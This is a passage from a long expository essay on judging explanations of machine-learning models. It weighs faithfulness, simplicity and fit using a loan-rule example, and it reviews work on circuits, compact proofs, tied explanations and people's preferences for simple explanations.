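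Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake such an explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking, since anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people do with an explanation. If a system highlighted random meaningful words when the model was right and random punctuation marks when it was wrong, its users would make better decisions, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works.

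The same warning applies to tests that compare explanations with human answers. In a 2022 benchmark by Saporta and colleagues, all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. The maps may have been poor, or they may have correctly shown that the model relied on the wrong parts of the image. Jacovi and Goldberg's second 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue.

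*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) tested explanations written by language models and found that the more plausible ones tended to be more faithful. The sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility using human-written explanations as its reference. Even with a positive correlation, individual explanations can still be convincing but false, and those are the ones that would mislead a judge.

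Explanations do not always make people more compliant either. Biran and McKeown asked 33 people to decide whether to buy shares, using a classifier's predictions. Participants followed the classifier 85% of the time without a justification and 81% of the time with a written and graphic one, while their accuracy rose from 24% to 32%. But this is weak evidence that they could tell good predictions from bad. The published figures imply that about 79% of the shares rose, so buying every share regardless of the classifier would have worked far better.

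The conflict seems sharpest when the model itself contradicts what people know. Zukerman requires explanations to fit warranted beliefs, such as the belief that obesity raises the risk of a heart attack. If a model treats obesity as lowering that risk, Zukerman holds that an explanation may openly report that the model's output contradicts accepted knowledge and still be consistent. The explainer can thus describe the model accurately without contradicting medicine, because "the model treats obesity as protective" is a claim about the model and can be true whether or not obesity protects the heart.

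The reply also shows that a reader's beliefs can safely determine which true facts about the model an explanation mentions, as with B's debt, but not what it says the model did. An explanation can then make an output both less surprising and less convincing. Once people learn that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on snow, they can see why it called a husky a wolf and why they should ignore that label. Similarly, if the bank had a policy against lending to anyone with a debt of 20 or more, B's explanation should say both that the model ignores debt at his income and that this breaks the policy.

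## Choosing when the criteria conflict or tie

If B's explanation also includes the fact that his approval breaks the bank's policy, it fits better with what a loan officer knows, but it gets longer. Improving an explanation on one criterion often makes it worse on another, so the explainer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

The easiest method is to choose the rule with the lowest weighted sum, which is the number of applicants the rule gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each of its conditions.

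| Rule | Conditions | Errors | Total at λ = 5 | At λ = 15 | At λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Approve if income is at least 50 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Approve if income is at least 50 and debt is below 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| The full rule | 3 | 0 | 15 | 45 | 75 |

λ is an exchange rate: the number of extra errors per hundred applicants that the explainer would accept to save one condition. The full rule wins when λ is below 10, the one-condition rule wins between 10 and 20, and above 20 the explainer does best to say "refuse everyone". The two-condition rule never wins alone. The closest it comes is at λ = 10, where it ties with the rules on either side of it at 30.

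Yet no other rule beats it on both errors and conditions, since every rule with fewer errors has more conditions. An explanation is on the *Pareto frontier* if no rival is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All four rules in the table are on the frontier. "Approve if debt is below 20" is not, because it makes 30 errors, while "approve if income is at least 50" makes 20 with the same number of conditions. We can reject such a rule without weighting the criteria. Kuhn accepted this minimal requirement, and his claim that reasonable scientists can disagree applies to the choice among the remaining rules.

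A weighted sum can miss parts of the frontier. If the two-condition rule made 9 errors, the weighted sum would select it for any λ between 9 and 11. If it made 11 errors, it would still be on the frontier, but no λ would select it. A hard limit, like LIME's limit of K words, can select it in both cases, because it makes the fewest errors of any rule with at most two conditions. A bank whose letters have room for two conditions should therefore set a limit rather than choose a λ.

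The sum can include more criteria, such as a penalty for rules that contradict each other, but each one needs its own weight. Some criteria also depend on the audience. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, propose judging interpretations by predictive accuracy (how well the model predicts), descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation matches the model) and relevancy to a human audience. Relevancy can reverse a ranking. Suppose the audience is the ten applicants who, like B, have incomes of 90 or more and debts of 20 or more. The shorter rule about incomes of 50 is right about all ten and the two-condition rule is wrong about all ten, so the two-condition rule is not on the frontier for this audience.

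### Bayes' rule as a source of weights

Bayes' rule seems to remove the need to choose λ, because it measures fit and simplicity in the same unit, log probability. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to state the explanation, then each extra bit has to improve the fit by at least one bit.

To use this on the loan rules, one has to attach a probability to each. A rule that claims certainty and errs once gives the observed data a probability of zero. "The model follows this rule 80% of the time" avoids that. Under this version of the one-condition rule, the hundred decisions have a log probability of

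$$80\log_2 0.8 + 20\log_2 0.2 \approx -72 \text{ bits}$$

The corresponding figures are −97 for refusing everyone, −47 for the two-condition rule and 0 for the full rule. Stating a condition takes roughly 9 bits: one for the feature, one for the direction and seven for a threshold between 0 and 127. Subtracting 9 bits for each condition gives −97, −81, −65 and −27. The full rule scores highest by a wide margin, and would still score highest until each condition took about 32 bits. With a thousand applicants, the fit would count ten times as much, but the conditions would require the same number of bits.

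This calculation identifies the rule that is most probably right. It doesn't help a bank decide what to tell an applicant who will read only one line, because the formula doesn't account for how much the applicant will read.

### Co-explanation and unification

Wojtowicz and DeDeo break the fit down further, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt their breakdown. For observations x₁ to xₙ,

$$\log p(x \mid E) = \underbrace{\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(x \mid E)}{\prod_i p(x_i \mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}}$$

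Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation predicts each observation in isolation, and co-explanation measures how much better it predicts them together. Each has a counterpart that can be computed before seeing any data, by averaging over the data expected if the explanation were true. These are *power* for descriptiveness and *unification* for co-explanation. (Unification here has a narrower meaning than accounting for more cases with the same content.) The sum of power and unification is *precision*, which is high when an explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes.

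Suppose the bank's network also decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit, and each decision goes in the customer's favour half the time. In one explanation, the two decisions come from unrelated checks. In the other, a shared check feeds both, so they agree 90% of the time. The network refuses a customer on both. The scores, in bits, are as follows.

| | Unrelated checks | Shared check |
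|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −2 | −2 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | 0.85 |
| Total fit | −2 | −1.15 |
| Power | −2 | −2 |
| Unification | 0 | 0.53 |
| Precision | −2 | −1.47 |

The shared check scores higher because it predicts that the decisions will match. If the customer had got the loan but not the higher limit, the shared check's fit would have been −4.32, worse than its rival's −2. Over ten customers, nine of whom got matching decisions, the shared check would score 5.3 bits higher, so the data would be about 40 times as probable under it as under its rival.

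Ayonrinde and Jaburi count precision as a virtue in its own right. Wojtowicz and DeDeo are more cautious. They note that a precise explanation is easier to refute and to learn from, but that the world may not be so predictable. They also point out that one school of statistics prefers the least precise explanation compatible with what is known. Favoring precision in the prior also risks counting it twice, because the shared check already got credit for its precise prediction when the decisions matched.

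The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on which variables describe the data. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give the example of doctors who record "temperature minus oxygenation" in place of the two separate measurements. The bank's data could similarly be recorded as the loan decision and whether the other decision matched it. Under the shared check, these have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 and are independent, so co-explanation falls from 0.85 to zero and descriptiveness rises by the same amount. The total fit is still −1.15, so the choice between the two explanations doesn't change. But saying how much of the shared check's success is due to unification requires first defending a choice of variables.

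### Objections to probabilistic measures

Some philosophers reject measuring explanatory virtues by a probabilistic relation between theory and data. They argue that the measures fail on standard examples of good scientific explanation, including causal explanations and excellent explanations that turned out to be false. They also argue that the measures don't match people's judgements of explanatory power and are useless for selecting hypotheses.

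An explanation can make a model's predictions probable without identifying their causes. In Rudin's example, a surrogate that uses race could give the predictions as high a probability as one that uses criminal history. Two proposals use more than the probability of the data to choose between explanations. Wojtowicz and DeDeo would put a preference for causal mechanisms into the prior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a causal chain before they compare virtues, so the probabilities only have to rank explanations that meet this requirement.

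An explanation known to be false has a posterior probability of zero, however much it explains, so by that standard the two-condition loan rule is no better than "refuse everyone". Adding an error rate avoids this problem, but it changes the claim from "the model does this" to "the model does this 90% of the time", which Rudin would call a summary of predictions.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo disagree with the critics about the evidence from psychology. They cite experiments in which people judging whether a patient had an invented disease responded both to how typical each symptom was and to whether the symptoms occurred in the usual combinations. But they also report that people often prefer the *less* unifying of two explanations, so the formulas don't simply describe people's preferences.

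The objection about selecting hypotheses is the strongest. If the total decides, the components add nothing to the decision, though they can still help to diagnose a bad one. For instance, Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists overrate co-explanation relative to simplicity, so they accept an elaborate hidden plot because it connects everything.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

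Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the idea that good explanations are hard to vary from the physicist David Deutsch, along with his example of the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is with Hades. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia's seasons refute it. But one could replace Demeter with any other grieving god without changing the myth's predictions, whereas changing any detail of the explanation that the earth's axis is tilted would change its predictions.

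Their score, log Acc(E) − k(E), has the same form as the Bayesian total, with complexity in place of the prior. They also require an explanation to be a *local maximum*, meaning that no small edit raises its score. The two-condition loan rule fails this test, because adding the third condition raises its score from −65 to −27. The full rule passes for deletions, since removing any condition lowers its score.

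A local maximum can also be a worthless explanation. The model discussed earlier approves people who meet exactly one of two independent conditions. The explanation "The model approves half of all applicants" scores −100 bits on a hundred decisions. Adding either condition alone leaves the fit at −100 and lowers the score by 9 bits, so no single added condition improves the explanation. Only adding both at once gives the rule that predicts every decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an edit as a list of changes to symbols and treat two explanations as close if they are "a small number" of edits apart. Whether the worthless explanation is a local maximum therefore depends on how many edits count as small.

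They also offer a measure of how ad hoc a patch is, based on work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler. A patch is ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward data but the rest of the explanation and the background theory make it less likely than it would otherwise be. The score is the size of that drop in probability. For the patch "unless the applicant is B", someone might think there is a 5% chance that a bank's model contains an exception for a named customer, but only a 1% chance after learning that this model receives only income and debt. The patch would then score 0.04. "Unless income is at least 90" would score lower, because a model that uses income could easily contain it.

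### Three criteria for circuits

Researchers who look for circuits face the same conflict between fit and size. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom left the bank, Tom sent a card to" with "Ann". Their circuit has 26 attention heads in 7 classes. Attention heads are components that move information between words. They judged the circuit on three criteria. Let M be the whole network, C the circuit, and F a measure of how well a set of components does the task with everything else disabled.

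- *Faithfulness* requires F(C) to be close to F(M). This is narrower than faithfulness in the sense of reporting the process behind an output.
- *Completeness* requires the circuit and the network to stay close when researchers disable the same parts in both. For every set K of parts of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- *Minimality* requires every part to matter. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that disabling v as well as K makes a large difference to F.

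Testing for completeness reveals backup routes that a faithful circuit can leave out. Suppose a network has two internal nodes, each of which copies the input. A circuit containing only the first node is faithful, but if a researcher disables that node in both the circuit and the network, the circuit always outputs 0 while the network still copies its input through the second node. Adding the second node makes the circuit complete. The two-node circuit also passes the minimality test, because each node matters once the other is disabled.

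The criteria conflict when many parts each matter a little. If one head supplies 90% of a network's score on a task and a hundred others supply 0.1% each, a circuit with only the large head falls 10% short of the network. Adding the hundred small heads closes the gap, but none of them passes the minimality test, because each changes the score by only 0.1% whatever else is disabled. Someone has to decide how small a contribution to ignore, and that decision serves the same purpose as λ.

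Wang and colleagues report that the three criteria support their circuit but also show gaps in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that it isn't always possible to satisfy all three, and that searching for the best circuit takes so much computation that algorithms usually find only an approximate one.

### Compact proofs

Another way to grade an explanation of a network is by how much work it saves someone trying to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. They then looked for short proofs that the models' predictive performance was at least a given figure.

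1. Reverse-engineer the network. These models paid much more attention to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one) and copied the number they attended to.
2. Write a program that uses this explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum performance from the network's parameters. Prove that the program can never overstate the performance of any network with this design.
3. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, have the program assume the worst.
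4. Compare the guarantee with the true performance, and count the arithmetic operations the program needs.

| Proof | Operations (rounded) | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

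The first proof tests all 16.8 million sequences and requires no understanding of how the model works. The second shows that if the model is right on certain simplified sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related, more varied sequences. This proof guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points below the first's and needs about four million times less computation. The third uses the account of how the model finds the maximum to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

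The refinement in the last two rows uses the finding that some quantities inside the network hardly vary. It doubles the guarantee for a proof of about the same length, which is fairly direct evidence that understanding the network tightens the bound. Gross and colleagues also compared the 151 models and found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when a model's attention was closer to the simple pattern the explanation assumes. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between models.

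The guarantee concerns success at the task, so even a perfect explanation of a bad model yields a low figure. Gross and colleagues correct for this by dividing the guarantee by the model's true performance. The method also doesn't choose a point on the frontier, so an engineer still has to decide whether a 95% guarantee is worth sixteen times the computation of a 70% one. Some of the proofs that simplified the network even more had guarantees close to zero, with no noticeable reduction in computation for a network of this size.

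Assuming the worst severely weakens a guarantee as errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error. They couldn't rule out that the errors all pushed in the same direction, so they had to allow for a combined error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Their models had a single layer and lacked some standard components, and they learned nothing qualitatively new from the proofs about how the models worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but wrote in 2025 that it was not known how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks.

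### Rules that tie

"Approve if income is at least 50" and "approve if income is at least 90" each have one condition and 80% fidelity, so they tie at every value of λ, but they make different errors. The first wrongly approves the 20 applicants with incomes of 50 to 89 and debts of 20 or more. The second wrongly refuses the 20 applicants in the same income range with debts below 20, including A.

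A further criterion can break the tie, but the choice of criterion may be arbitrary. The F1 score for approvals favors the first rule, which scores 0.80 to the second rule's 0.67. The F1 score for refusals favors the second rule, by 0.86 to 0.80. Nothing about the model makes either calculation more correct, so the choice between them can depend on whether someone is more interested in approvals or refusals.

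Both of these rules are wrong, so querying the model further will expose their errors. A tie between explanations that make no errors is more troubling. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such ties in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in many ways. For example, a network could test that at least one input is 1 and that the two are not both 1, or it could test separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

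Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies.

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each had an average of 536 interpretations, in which every neuron in the circuit corresponds to some logical operation consistent with its activity. That makes 45,543 explanations.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested just two candidates and searched for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that predicted the result of every swap of activity between inputs. Both algorithms had some.

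As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the 45,543 explanations are not all different accounts of how to compute XOR. The networks are tiny. In a larger one, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked. Any valid circuit for the whole network could continue through any of these. This suggests that ties don't vanish with size, but it is weak evidence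 about language models.

#### Matching any network to any algorithm

More explanations tie if researchers may match a network's activity to an algorithm in any way they like. In swap tests, they often transform the activity into new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and transform the result back. They usually use only linear transformations, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

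The assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs produce different activity in each layer and that each layer's activity can still lead to any output. Intuitively, a flexible enough transformation can identify every input from its activity, look up what the algorithm would do with that input, and set the activity to produce the required output. The transformation then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

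Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments where language models with random parameters scored 100% on swap tests for the task that Wang and colleagues studied. The smallest trained models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm for it. On a separate task about whether pairs of objects are equal, flexible transformations scored over 80% on small random networks.

More encouragingly, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect score as training went on. The complexity of the transformation therefore gives some indication of whether the network has learned the algorithm. But a researcher who uses it again has to weigh complexity against accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to do this.

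### Remedies for a tie

#### Asking richer questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the smallest possible case, the network whose two nodes both copy the input. There are four candidate circuits. The table shows how often each circuit mispredicts the network's output when half the inputs are 1, first with the network unchanged and then with one node forced to 1.

| Nodes in the circuit | Left alone | First node forced to 1 | Second node forced to 1 |
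|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| First only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Second only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits tie when we don't intervene on the network. A preference for smaller circuits leaves two, both wrong. Because the nodes are interchangeable, no preference that treats them alike can choose between those two. A preference for *larger* circuits would select the correct one, which has both nodes, contrary to the paper's claim that no preference treating the nodes alike can select a single circuit. Forcing each node to 1 in turn leaves only the correct circuit.

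As long as at least one candidate is correct on every question, a new question can only remove candidates from the tie. For explanations of inputs and outputs, new questions are also easy to answer. For example, the two income rules give different results for A, and running the model on her application shows that the second is wrong.

It is harder to know what to ask inside a network than in the two-node example, where anyone can see both routes. Méloux and colleagues still found 159 matches when they swapped activity, which is a demanding test.

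#### Narrowing the candidates

The alternative is to admit fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only linear transformations or only rules with one condition. This prevents the trivial matches that Sutter and colleagues describe, but they also cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so the restriction could exclude the correct explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation carries the same risk, and it may still leave several candidates, as Méloux and colleagues found in their networks. They also question dismissing an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node.

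*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how badly the best remaining candidate does, to check whether the restriction was too severe. This works for the loan model. If the bank considers only one-condition rules, the best one gets about 20 in 100 applicants wrong, which is a clear warning. The check fails for the two-node network, because a researcher who admits only one-node circuits and tests them without intervening on the network will find a candidate that makes no errors. The check's reliability depends on the questions used to test the candidates, so narrowing the candidates can't replace asking more questions.

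#### Reporting every survivor

When a tie remains, the same paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily. For the two-node network before any intervention, this means reporting that either route would be enough and that the evidence doesn't show which one the network uses.

A reader can't go through 45,543 explanations but may need only what they have in common. Both income rules predict that the model refuses people with incomes below 50 and approves those with incomes of 90 or more, and both are right about all 60 of these applicants. Their predictions differ for the 40 applicants in between, so the bank can see where another question would be useful. The remaining explanations could share a mistake, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that they are right, but in this case reporting both rules is more informative than choosing one.

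#### Whether a tie matters

Some ties do not need to be broken. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against the assumption that every network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, and researchers can likewise choose the division that best serves prediction or control. On this view, it need not be a problem if a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary splits the feature for "animal" into "bird" and "other animal".

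That reply covers explanations at different levels of detail, which can all be true together. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by fixing both what the explanation was for and how it could simplify the network. They still allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions.

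A tie is harmless as long as the tied explanations agree on everything people will use them for. Someone who only wants to predict the two-node network's output can use any of the three circuits that fit. But an engineer who wants to stop the network from outputting 1, and who believes the circuit with only the first node, will disable that node and find that the output hasn't changed.

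## Which explanations people prefer and which help them

How good an explanation is for its readers depends on what they will use it for, and so does whether a tie between explanations matters. Experiments on readers measure three things: how much people like an explanation, whether it lets them predict or change the model's output, and whether it leads them to better decisions.

An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the others. Suppose the bank tells applicant A, with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, that the model approved her because she manages her money responsibly. She will probably enjoy reading this, but she can't use it to work out what would happen if her debt rose to 25. She could work that out from the rule "approve if income is at least 50 and debt is below 20". The rule could also improve her decisions, but only if she has a relevant one to make, such as whether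 to borrow another ten thousand elsewhere before she next applies.

### Preference for a single cause

Simple explanations are often also more probable, which makes it hard to show that people like them for their simplicity. In a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, people had to explain why Cheryl was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They rated "she is pregnant" above "she has mononucleosis, has stopped exercising and has a virus". But if each of these four causes had a probability of 10%, pregnancy would be 100 times as probable as the other three occurring together.

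Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, set out to separate simplicity from probability. She asked students to choose the most satisfying explanation for an alien's two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When she didn't say how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. However, 39% of those who did so said that one disease was more likely than two, so they may have assumed that all three were equally common.

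In a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most lopsided version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two diseases. If the two common diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both, so Treda is about ten times as likely to have the pair as the single disease. More than a third of the students who saw this version still chose the single disease, as did 71% of students across all eight versions.

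As a group, the students responded to the frequencies roughly as they should have, but they started with a preference for the single disease. Lombrozo estimates that they behaved as if they were using

$$\text{odds of the single disease} = 4 \times \frac{P(D_1)}{P(D_2)\,P(D_3)}$$

where D₁ is the single disease and D₂ and D₃ are the pair. The 95% confidence interval for the factor of 4 runs from 2.3 to 6. If the frequencies make the pair twice as likely, the single disease should have a probability of 33%, but the factor raises this to 67%.

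This estimate uses the share of people who chose an explanation as a measure of how strongly the group believed it. But someone who only wanted to be right would choose the pair whenever it was even slightly more probable. Lombrozo also asked for the most *satisfying* explanation, so a student could have known that the pair was more probable and still preferred the other answer. About half of the students, however, justified their choice by its probability, which suggests that many took simplicity as a sign of truth. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, because the 69% of students who could multiply the probabilities when asked were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose the pair.

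People no longer preferred the simpler explanation in another of Lombrozo's experiments, where the evidence left no doubt that the complex one was more probable. In an earlier study by Lagnado, 20 computer science graduates who were told the probability of the pair also based their judgments on it. People therefore seem to rely on simplicity most when nobody has worked out the probabilities for them. A bank that gives the rule "approve if income is at least 50" can help by saying that the rule is wrong for 20 in 100 applicants, so that readers don't have to judge it by its length.

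Preferring simple explanations can also distort how people remember the evidence. Lombrozo showed another group of students the test results of 75 aliens for each disease, asked them to explain Treda's symptoms, and then asked how common each disease was. Students who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. A loan officer who decides that debt explains most refusals might remember more high-debt applicants than there were.

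The strength of the preference for simplicity depends on what one counts and what one is explaining. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* uses "node simplicity" for the number of causes an explanation cites. One can instead count only the unexplained causes. Suppose insomnia explains a patient's fatigue and a poor appetite explains her weight loss. Adding that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite raises the number of causes from two to three but lowers the number of unexplained causes from two to one.

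*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* measures simplicity by counting unexplained causes. Its 544 participants strongly preferred the simpler explanation when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, as in the alien experiments. They preferred it only modestly when one cause competed with two that were jointly sufficient for a single effect, and they preferred the more complex explanation for a third causal structure. A's approval resembles the second case, because it is a single effect that required both a high enough income and a low enough debt. The strong preference in the alien experiments may therefore not extend to most loan decisions.

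### Preference for narrow scope

In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) found that people often prefer explanations with smaller *latent scope*, the number of effects that an explanation predicts but nobody has observed. Kuhn, by contrast, thought a good theory should have consequences well beyond the observations that prompted it.

Suppose a patient has a fever, and two equally common diseases always cause fever. One of them also always causes a low blood count, but nobody has tested the patient's blood. The fever fits both equally well, so each disease has a probability of 50%. In problems like this, people found the explanation with fewer unobserved effects (here, the disease that doesn't lower the blood count) both more satisfying and more likely. They still preferred it in an experiment that varied the information about how common each cause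 was.

Stephan (2023) doubts that this is always a mistake. In six experiments with 2,200 participants, the preference depended on how the question was worded and on how easy people thought the missing effect would have been to notice. For example, a doctor who doesn't mention a rash has probably not seen one. Suppose a rash would go unreported half the time. Then a report of fever alone is twice as probable if the patient has the disease that doesn't cause a rash. That disease therefore has a probability of 67%, and people are right to prefer it. Stephan found that faulty reasoning explained only part of the preference.

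Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) reply in *The latent scope bias* that the bias is robust and replicable, drawing on 35 earlier studies, Stephan's own experiments and two new ones. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a preference can appear reliably and still come from sensible assumptions about what a doctor would have mentioned.

An explanation's untested predictions are easier to check when it explains a model than in medicine. The rule that explains A's approval also implies that the model would approve someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 19. A cautious reader may hold this prediction against the rule because it is untested, but an explainer can run the model on that case and report that the prediction is right.

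### Explanations that people found on the internet

Psychologists can control every probability when they use invented diseases, but the resulting explanations are much shorter and tidier than those people usually read. Zemla and colleagues (2017) used real explanations from "Explain Like I'm 5", a Reddit forum. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, these covered history, public health, law and social policy. Participants rated each explanation's overall quality and specific attributes that might be relevant to that quality. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* cites this study among those suggesting that people sometimes prefer complex explanations.

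Ratings of existing answers can't easily show why, because an answer that mentions more causes may also contain more evidence or come from someone who knows more about the subject. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* proposes, based on four studies, that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If so, a true one-line explanation of a diagnosis by a network with billions of parameters could seem inadequate. That would be a poor reason to lengthen the explanation, because a large network can compute a simple function.

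### Ratings of simple, conservative and unifying explanations

The experiments on aliens and diseases tested explanations of events, whereas *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models*, by Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, applied the philosophers' criteria to explanations of a model. The example of the car with four doors and a large boot comes from this study. In that example, the unifying explanation adds that the model accepts 70 of 80 such cars.

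A conservative explanation instead accounts for whatever makes the output surprising. For example, if the car is expensive to maintain, the explanation might also show that this counted against the car but that the doors and boot counted for more.

The study measured how much people liked the explanations, along with four attributes from Hoffman and colleagues (2018): whether an explanation is complete, helps people understand the AI, contains no extraneous information, and entices them to act on the prediction. Zukerman reports that people rated the unifying and conservative explanations about equally on all five measures. She concludes that explanations with wide coverage deserve more research. That is reasonable, since conservative explanations already had strong support in the XAI literature and unifying ones had received little attention.

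Near-equal average ratings are weaker evidence that the two kinds of explanation are equally good, because an average can hide opposite preferences. If half the readers give the unifying explanation 6 and the conservative one 2, and the other half do the reverse, both average 4. Such a split is plausible, because a reader who expected the model to reject the car has a question that other readers don't. In earlier research on decision trees, Maruf and colleagues studied how people's views of explanations depend on their goals and background information.

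The two kinds of explanation also support different inferences. A reader can use "70 of 80" to estimate how often the model would accept another car with four doors and a large boot. The conservative explanation gives no such figure, but it shows that maintenance costs affect the model's output. If researchers asked people to predict the model's output for new cars, either kind could be much more useful than the other, depending on the cars.

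Ratings also can't show whether an explanation is false. If a programming error changed "70 of 80" to "78 of 80", readers couldn't tell, and they might well like the explanation more because the model would seem more consistent. When people rate how well an explanation helps them understand the AI, the rating measures only whether they feel it helps. That feeling needs a separate check, especially for this type of model, because Dervovic and colleagues found that even skilled people couldn't reliably work out a small logistic model's outputs from its weights.

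### Predicting a model's output and changing it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested what people could do after seeing explanations of models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the models were right almost 90% of the time, so participants had few beliefs of their own to rely on.

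The 173 participants each worked through 30 reviews in about 90 minutes.

1. Read a review and guess whether the model calls it genuine or fake.
2. See the model's output and its confidence.
3. Edit the review to lower that confidence, without changing what it says about the stay. The output and confidence update after each edit, and the time limit is three minutes.
4. After every two training reviews, do the same for one test review.

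Some groups also saw explanations on the training reviews, but only after guessing, and never on the test reviews. Seeing an explanation first can give the answer away, because if most of the highlighted words point to "fake", a reader can guess the output without having learned anything about the model.

For one of the models, a version of BERT, two groups saw local explanations from LIME or Integrated Gradients as highlighted words. For two more groups, Arora and colleagues built a global surrogate, a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight. They trained it on BERT's outputs for 13,700 other reviews, and it matched BERT on 88.2% of them. One of these groups saw the words in each review highlighted according to these weights. The other also received a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each output.

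| Explanation of BERT during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Average fall in confidence on test reviews (points) | Test outputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Surrogate's word weights | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Surrogate's word weights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing BERT's output, but the group with the word list was much better at changing it. Arora and colleagues estimate that people given both the list and the weights lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than people given no explanation (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). The estimated benefit of the weights alone was 5 points, but the interval runs from −0.7 to 10.7, so they may have had no effect.

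People can succeed at editing and fail at guessing because the tasks require different knowledge. Guessing an output requires adding up the evidence from the whole review, whereas lowering the model's confidence only requires knowing a few words that matter. The list also gave people words to insert, while highlighting only marks words that are already there. In the group with the list, about 18% of insertions on test reviews contained a listed word.

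This result supports surrogates against Rudin's objection that they may use different features from the model. Participants edited reviews that BERT then classified, so at least some of the surrogate's words must have affected BERT's classifications. The surrogate was useful even though it disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight.

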